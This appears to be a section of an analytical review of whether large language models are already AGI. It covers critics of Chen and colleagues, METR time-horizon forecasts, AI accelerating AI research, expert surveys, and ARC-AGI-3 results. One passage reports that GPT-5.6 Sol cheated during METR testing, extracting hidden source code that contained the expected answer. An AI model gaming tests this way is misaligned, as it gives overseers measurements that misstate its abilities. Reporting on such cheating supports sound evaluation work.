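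Daniel Story points out an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They define AGI by comparison with what humans can do, but call it bias when critics require a human ability such as controlling movement. They could fix this by explicitly excluding motor control, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but AGI would then cover much less of the work people do for a living than the term suggests.

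On agency, they concede that LLMs don't form independent goals, and that even agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Conner thought this argument far too quick. A contributor to Leiter Reports gave a reason someone might think so: in an unfamiliar situation nobody has said what the task is, so a general intelligence has to work out for itself what is worth doing.

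A manager sent to open an office abroad, and told only to make it a success, has to work out for herself that she must first get a missing licence and then deal with a landlord who won't answer letters. An AI agent given the same vague instruction can also set itself smaller goals, though perhaps less reliably. Neither the manager nor the agent chooses the final goal, so the objection works only if a generally intelligent system must have ultimate aims of its own. Another contributor to Leiter Reports thought models lack such aims mostly because companies don't want to sell products that develop unpredictable goals.

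Their answer to the objection about inefficient learning is the weakest of the five. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while LLMs need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took only one. The two are equally good at chess, but most people would call the faster learner more gifted. Chollet's definition of intelligence implies the same, and Chen and colleagues assume he is wrong without arguing for it.

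In-context learning provides a better answer. Training an LLM takes an enormous amount of text, but the trained model can then learn a made-up task from a few examples, and it is fairer to compare this second kind of learning with an adult's learning at work. However, what a model learns in one conversation doesn't change the model, so the lesson is lost unless the software around the model saves it in notes or the developers train the model again. Someone who thinks general intelligence is the ability to learn and retain what one has learned still has a good reason to deny that LLMs have it.

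### If intelligence is performance

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question. He separates the metaphysical question of what intelligence is from the epistemological question of how anyone could find out that a machine has it. The distinction exposes a gap in Chen and colleagues' commentary. If general intelligence *is* doing enough tasks well enough, then good performance is itself intelligence, and the comparison with how people judge each other is unnecessary. If intelligence lies behind the performance, then they have to show that performance is good evidence of it in machines as well as in people.

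Suppose first that general intelligence is a matter of performance. Then much of the disagreement is about the label. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people often use for superintelligence and that brings to mind robots from science fiction. It also objects that human-level intelligence consists of many related abilities, so LLMs may have it in one sense and lack it in another. The first objection concerns only the wording. Chen and colleagues could delete "AGI" from their article and keep their argument, although the article would have caused less debate. The second objection casts doubt on whether the question has a single yes-or-no answer, but LLMs could still have every ability that Chen and colleagues list.

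Quattrociocchi and colleagues also charge Chen and colleagues with redefining AGI. They say that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that people later weakened it to mean success on tests or in the economy. This history is oversimplified, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about which human jobs a machine could take over. Even if they were right about the original meaning, people could still ask whether LLMs are intelligent in Chen and colleagues' sense.

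Their more serious criticism is that LLMs don't perform well enough. They argue that developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests, so high scores may not carry over to slightly different situations in the real world. If so, LLMs have less depth than Chen and colleagues think, and may not meet Chen and colleagues' own definition of general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had accepted part of this criticism in 2023. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do many related things that the exam didn't cover, but a model trained for the exam may not be able to.

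Some of the evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is less convincing. They point out that few firms report large returns from AI, but Narayanan's account of the electric factory shows that a powerful technology can take decades to pay off. They also dismissed the mathematical results available at the time as a rapid search through existing techniques. That reasonably described some solutions to minor problems, but it is hard to apply to a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859.

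### If intelligence lies behind performance

The philosopher Tim Maudlin denies that intelligence is a matter of behaviour at all. A machine that looked up its replies in a table of every possible conversation, with a good reply to each, would answer as well as a person, but nobody would call it intelligent.

Such a machine could not exist. There are 27 possibilities for each character of a message made only of letters and spaces, so a table covering every possible message of 100 characters would need

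$$27^{100} \approx 10^{143}$$

entries, while the visible universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Leaving out the gibberish would shorten the table, but every further message in a conversation would multiply its length again. Maudlin knows that the table is impossibly large and says that this doesn't matter, because the example is about the concept of intelligence. He is right about the concept: good behaviour doesn't *mean* intelligence. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that it is good evidence, and an explanation that could never be true doesn't weaken the evidence much. Maudlin goes on to say that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being bigger than the universe. That assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

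In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and LLMs as black boxes, when only people are. Nobody fully knows how the human mind produces behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from people. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what LLMs do without mentioning intelligence, so to establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

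He is right that the two cases differ, but his standard is impossible to meet. Everything an LLM does results from its mechanism, and this would be true even if it were a genius. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an Italian essay on the letter, Vannacci says that such evidence is possible in principle, but it is hard to imagine what it could be. By the same standard, human behaviour would stop being evidence of intelligence if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

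Knowing that developers trained LLMs to predict text does little to settle whether they have general intelligence, as was also the case with Dignum's argument. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that the claim that LLMs are "just next-token predictors" needs further justification. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci himself grants that the steps behind an answer are hard to retrace.

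A more modest version of the same worry is stronger. Maudlin compares it to buying apples. In an ordinary grocery, a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. A glance is no longer enough if the shopper learns that many people have spent years making imitation apples and that the shop may stock them. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that judging LLMs by their language is circular, because their developers trained them to produce the kind of language that people take as a sign of thought.

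This weakens the inference from behaviour but doesn't rule it out. A tester who doubts a model can give it problems that imitation alone wouldn't solve, just as a shopper who doubts an apple can cut it open or taste it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe one such study, in which people and LLMs judged whether news sources were reliable. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the LLMs tended to answer confidently, even when told that the evidence was uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as proof that similar answers can hide different processes. But the researchers found the difference by looking at behaviour beyond the final answers.

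Chen and colleagues are therefore right that behaviour can show intelligence in a machine, but wrong to suggest that we need no more behavioural evidence for a machine than for a person. An employer can assume that an applicant with a law degree will notice when a client's story doesn't add up, because people who can pass law exams usually can. If an LLM passes the same exams, the employer still has to check whether it would notice.

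## The argument that AGI is a few years away, and the forecasts for and against it

Chen and colleagues think AGI already exists. Most heads of the big AI laboratories set a higher standard for AGI, but expect AI to meet it within a few years. They argue that AI systems have become steadily more capable as developers gave them more computing power and found better ways to train them, and that nothing suggests this is about to stop. They add that AI now helps build its successors, which should speed up progress further.

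### What the laboratory leaders expect

Amodei made both points in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He wrote that AI's abilities had risen smoothly while public opinion swung between excitement and disappointment. Since AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, he thought it might be only one or two years before one generation of AI could build the next by itself. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, he is the only laboratory head with an official timetable, which puts "powerful AI" between late 2026 and early 2027, a window that has just opened.

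Hassabis is more cautious. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50% and thought that reaching it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He also said that programming and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science, where checking an answer may take an experiment.

OpenAI's leaders don't agree on how close the company is to AGI. Huxiu collected three of their answers, all given within ten days around the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Altman said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Greg Brockman, the president, welcomed journalists to the AGI era, and when one asked whether this was an official announcement, he said that AGI had become more of a spiritual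 concept. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a more useful target because people could at least give such a system research to do and look at the results.

### Timing people to measure machines

Forecasters who want something firmer than an executive's impression usually turn to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and its measure of a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time. One way to write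 the curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model for which $h$ is two hours and $b$ is 1. It has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 20% on an eight-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up. A long task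 in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. The people METR timed were also unfamiliar with each task, like new employees, so someone who already knew the system might need much less time.

The time horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that version would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. The newest models succeed at nearly all the shorter tasks, so their scores depend mostly on the long ones, whose lengths are the least certain.

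Uncertainty in the human times has a fairly small effect on forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes four months.

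Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty. He found that for AI, tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This accounts for some of the trend's early speed. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular again, so extrapolations from today's models are less affected by this problem.

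### When would an AI do a month's work?

Huxiu reported that GPT-6 Astra could work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. These figures are probably out of date, and Huxiu may have taken them from an older model. In March, Cotra (2026) had reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

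In November, METR published new measurements from a suite of longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that on this suite Astra and other recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles every 3.6 months. He gives no success rate, but it is most likely 50%, the rate in METR's standard chart.

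A working month is about 167 hours. A model with a horizon of $h$ hours needs $\log_2(167/h)$ doublings to get there. From 12 hours that is 3.8 doublings, which take 15 months at four months each. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, the dates are:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (Faisal's working week) | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
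| 12 hours at 50% (Huxiu) | 3.8 | December 2027 | November 2028 |
| 70 minutes at 80% (Huxiu) | 7.2 | January 2029 | November 2030 |

Even in the slowest case, the horizon reaches a month of work before 2031, which explains why people who trust the trend expect so much so soon. But the projection assumes that the doubling continues at a constant rate, that METR's tasks are a fair sample of the work in question, and that the horizon can still be measured. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its older task suite, and the new suite relies mostly on estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

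Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's horizon was anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated these attempts. In working time, that range runs from less than two days to more than a month.

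A one-month horizon would not meet any of the usual definitions of AGI. METR's older tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### From tests to ordinary work

In November, METR added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation that its own researchers might use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model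 had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

Ramez Naam thinks the difference between tests and real work makes the forecasts unreliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates with what OpenAI and Google have published about agents doing their employees' tasks. Faisal reports Naam's figures for the real horizon at 80% success as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's estimates for the same models based on their general test scores were 33 and 41 times longer. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would need 9.3 doublings to reach a month of work. It would get there in late 2029 at the faster rate and early 2032 at the slower one, but Naam argues that the real horizon has been growing more slowly than the charts predict.

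OpenAI's own numbers also show a large gap at a 50% success rate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a post from November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. If success falls with task length in the usual way, the 50% horizon on this work is at most about three hours, less than a tenth of the working week that METR's suite suggests.

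However, the same agents had completed only 23% of such tasks in March. On the simple curve above, with $b$ equal to 1, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the horizon nearly tripled, doubling about every four and a half months. This estimate is rough, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as they learned what agents are good at. Still, it suggests that the 50% horizon on real work may be growing about as fast as METR's, from a much lower level. But Naam's figures are for 80% success, and ordinary failures may be declining more slowly than the 50% horizon is rising.

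Naam considers the objection that some employee requests are impossible as stated. If more than a fifth were, no agent could reach an 80% success rate even on five-minute jobs. This might explain part of a 33-fold gap, but probably not most of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar result at the research group Epoch AI, where none of six leading models met the standard expected of an employee on the group's real tasks.

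Someone who expects slow, steady progress can accept all this and move the forecast a few years later. Reaching AGI by 2027 or 2028 from such a low level would require progress to speed up.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That would be a very fast change, but Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models to decide which work Claude had led. Handing over one part of the work also may not get the whole finished much sooner, as with Narayanan's 30-week software project.

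Choosing what to try next is a large part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice was as good as or better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results seem inconsistent with the failures on METR's judgement tasks, though picking the next step in somebody else's project is easier than designing a whole evaluation from scratch.

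What a forecaster most wants to know is how much faster the models themselves are improving. In August, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster because of AI but probably not yet twice as fast. Then METR investigated with access to internal data and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result: capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

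The public can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's involvement still makes the finding more credible than a claim from Anthropic alone. The finding also surprised people who might have been expected to welcome it. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI progress, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

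Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, drew out what a doubling would imply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the idea that capability depends on computing power multiplied by the quality of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, two in total. To get four units while computing power still contributes one, methods have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour $L$ and experimental computing $C$ matter equally, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

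$$\sqrt{L \times C}$$

Tripling the rate takes nine times the labour if $C$ grows no faster than before. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

She argues that this could compound, since better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI. If it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her formula can also support a slower forecast. Doubling the pace again, from four units to eight, would require methods to contribute seven of those units, which would take 49 times the original labour. If some experiments take weeks on a fixed number of chips, no amount of labour would be enough. Her forecast depends on AI's contribution growing faster than these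 obstacles. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

The other laboratories' evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt, its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and the company attributed a better-than-expected model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Something may have changed in between, but until Google DeepMind publishes newer data, its measurements deserve more weight than his remark.

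OpenAI also published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so something has improved training a great deal. We can't tell from these figures whether AI was responsible. We also can't use them to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how low the loss of a generally intelligent system would be.

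There is therefore good evidence of some acceleration, at least at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that it will compound. Mowshowitz reports an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it is automated by the end of that year. Extending a curve that rose from under 1% to 26% in six months is bound to produce a result like that, but the result is little evidence of whether the last tenth of the work will be as easy to hand over as the first.

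### Three experts who expect it to take longer

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He had tried using agents for his own work and found that they lacked too many abilities, including the ability to learn something and remember it. He thought these problems were all solvable but that solving them would take that long. He joked that this made him a pessimist by San Francisco standards. He said this a year before the systems in METR's November update existed, so his estimate is better evidence of how much was missing then than of how much is missing now.

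Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, has said that AGI is decades away, perhaps longer, if it means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. One reason he gave in late 2025 was how much manual labour it takes to train AI. Engineers have to prepare data and adjust complicated recipes for each new skill, and he didn't believe this process alone could lead to AGI. This reason is unusually easy to test because it fails if AI takes over the manual labour, and Anthropic's 26% suggests that this has started to happen.

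Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that scaling up LLMs won't produce human-level intelligence, and that AI needs models that learn how the physical world behaves. In a talk in October 2024, he said that getting his proposed alternative to work would take years, if not a decade. His hopes for human-level AI therefore aren't much later than Hassabis's. Like Domingos, he can consistently believe that the laboratories are taking the wrong approach and that AGI might still come fairly soon.

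### What the surveys asked

Surveys seem to offer a way past individual opinions, but their results vary enormously with the question.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, with different groups answering each question | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
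| The same survey | | When will it be possible to automate every occupation fully? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AAAI, report of March 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | A panel of experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting | If it happens this century, when will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) |

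The AI Impacts results are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. Yet the researchers surveyed put the two events 69 years apart. Perhaps "every occupation" made them think of nurses and judges, while "every task" made them think of things like translating a sentence. Whatever the reason, nobody should treat a median of 2047 as a measurement. Forecasts were also later when researchers were asked for the chance of an event by a given year than when they were asked for the year in which it would reach a given chance.

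The AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, asked in its survey whether scaling up current approaches was likely to produce AGI. It did not ask when AGI would arrive, though people often cite the survey as showing that most experts think AGI is far off. Someone who expects a new method to produce AGI in 2029 should answer that scaling up current approaches is unlikely to succeed. Even Hassabis, who thinks AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs, might have sided with the 76% who gave that answer. The respondents also had in mind the approaches of around 2024, before companies had made much use of long training in reasoning and acting.

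The Forecasting Research Institute's question is the clearest of these, and its panel answered most recently. It also sets a very high bar. If AI outperformed top professionals in 95% of occupations by 2030 but still lost to the best trial lawyers until 2050, the right answer would be 2050, even though OpenAI would have met most of its own definition two decades earlier. But the panel was also asked to assume that the event happens this century, and the median would be later if the forecasts allowed for it happening after that or never. The panel and the laboratory leaders do disagree, but some of the twenty-year gap between them comes from the difference between outperforming people in "most" occupations and in "every" occupation.

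Past forecasts have erred in both directions. When AI Impacts had asked the question about tasks a year earlier, the median was 2060, so a year of progress moved it 13 years closer. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of exceeding roughly 40. By March, as Cotra admitted, this already looked much too conservative, and Astra seems to have reached about 40 hours by September. Amodei erred in the other direction when he predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic, which uses AI more heavily than almost any other company, reported passing 90% in September 2026, about a year late.

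## What the tests of general intelligence measure

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists that in a couple of years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. Four days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, a research association, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's phrase "the AGI era" as a historical claim, like saying that the smartphone era began with the first crude smartphone, which may turn out to be true but which nobody can measure now.

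Brockman announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which the best models had scored under 1% in March.

Most of the experts who replied were impressed by Astra but unconvinced about AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was sure there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures don't by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence, since most professors can't speak Finnish and eight-year-olds in Finland can. It matters more how many such failures there are and whether the system can learn to overcome them.

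Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that Astra had not achieved AGI, on the grounds that no definition was stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is an equally good reason to reject Brockman's claim and to avoid asserting the opposite. Altman seemed to partly agree with Johnson when he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast at around the same time.

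In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the day of the release, Gary Marcus thought the model was a genuine advance. He was delighted that it wrote out explicit symbolic models of the games, something he had argued for years that AI should do. But he didn't know how robust this ability was, and he expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

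The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds tests around his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The model's instructions tell it only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

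The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so a model gains little from training on internet text. The games do require some basic knowledge, for example that objects persist when something covers them and that some things move with a purpose. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

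Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. For every level a machine completes, its score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the machine took and $h$ is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. There is a cap on the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

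Suppose people need 10 actions for each level. A machine finishes the first level in 10 actions and the next two in 20 each, then gets stuck. It earns full marks on level one and a quarter of the marks on levels two and three. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1(1) + 2(0.25) + 3(0.25)}{15} = 15\%$$

although it finished three levels out of five. A very low score can therefore hide some real progress.

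The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that an ordinary person can solve them all. The baseline for each level also leaves out the people who failed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's own logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring method would put the average well below 100% anyway.

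The score counts only actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. This suits Chollet's definition, which is about how much experience a learner needs, but it leaves out the cost. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game if it covered all 55 games in the set. A human tester cost the foundation between $13 and $18.

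### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than on either earlier ARC test. When the foundation launched it in March, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 held the record at 30.2% by 24 July. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the latest come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

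| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

(Mowshowitz had given 79% for Fable 5.2 in November.)

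With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected even an AI that solved the games to need far more exploration than a person, and had expected this difference to keep separating AI from people. Instead, it found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

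Even Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness is a strong result. If OpenAI's estimate for human testers is about right, Astra's score on the harder private games is higher than the average person's on the easier public ones.

### What the harness changes

The same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it, and the difference is mostly a matter of memory.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on puzzle games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI then changed two settings to match its own products. One kept the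 reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reports, that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. By September it was publishing results for both. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own system for keeping and summarising the model's reasoning. Astra's scores varied with the harness and with how much reasoning the testers allowed it:

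| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the top right-hand figure. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best on the standard harness.

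Oddly, the left-hand column shows that Astra did twice as well on the standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. The harness deletes private reasoning but keeps visible replies, so with reasoning off, Astra may have done its thinking in its replies, where it was preserved. This is a guess, but it fits the idea that Astra's main difficulty was remembering what it had worked out.

The harness can't have supplied the model's understanding of the games, because the adapter is general-purpose software and holds no hints about them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but that poorly describes a setting that stops a model from forgetting its plans. A person whose reasoning vanished after every move would do badly too. Bauschard adds that people rely on notebooks and software, and that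 it isn't obvious why a machine should have to work without tools.

Other harnesses do contain a lot of human ingenuity. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the foundation's annual competition that requires a freely available model to test hypotheses in short bursts of moves. The model records confirmed rules, rejected rules and any reusable code in files. The system's designers had told the model a lot about how to investigate a game. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics processor, but it cannot be ranked against Astra because the two played different games.

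ARC Prize is therefore right not to treat scores from specially built harnesses as progress towards AGI. The provider adapter is harder to judge. A company choosing an agent should care about the adapted score, because it will use the agent with its memory switched on. But someone comparing models needs the same conditions for each. The Next Web concedes that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

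### Why a full score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize congratulated OpenAI and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games are small and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each has a fixed goal, which the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* correctly describes novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as demands that real tasks also make. But a nurse on a ward or a manager opening an office abroad also has to deal with people who change their minds and with goals that conflict.

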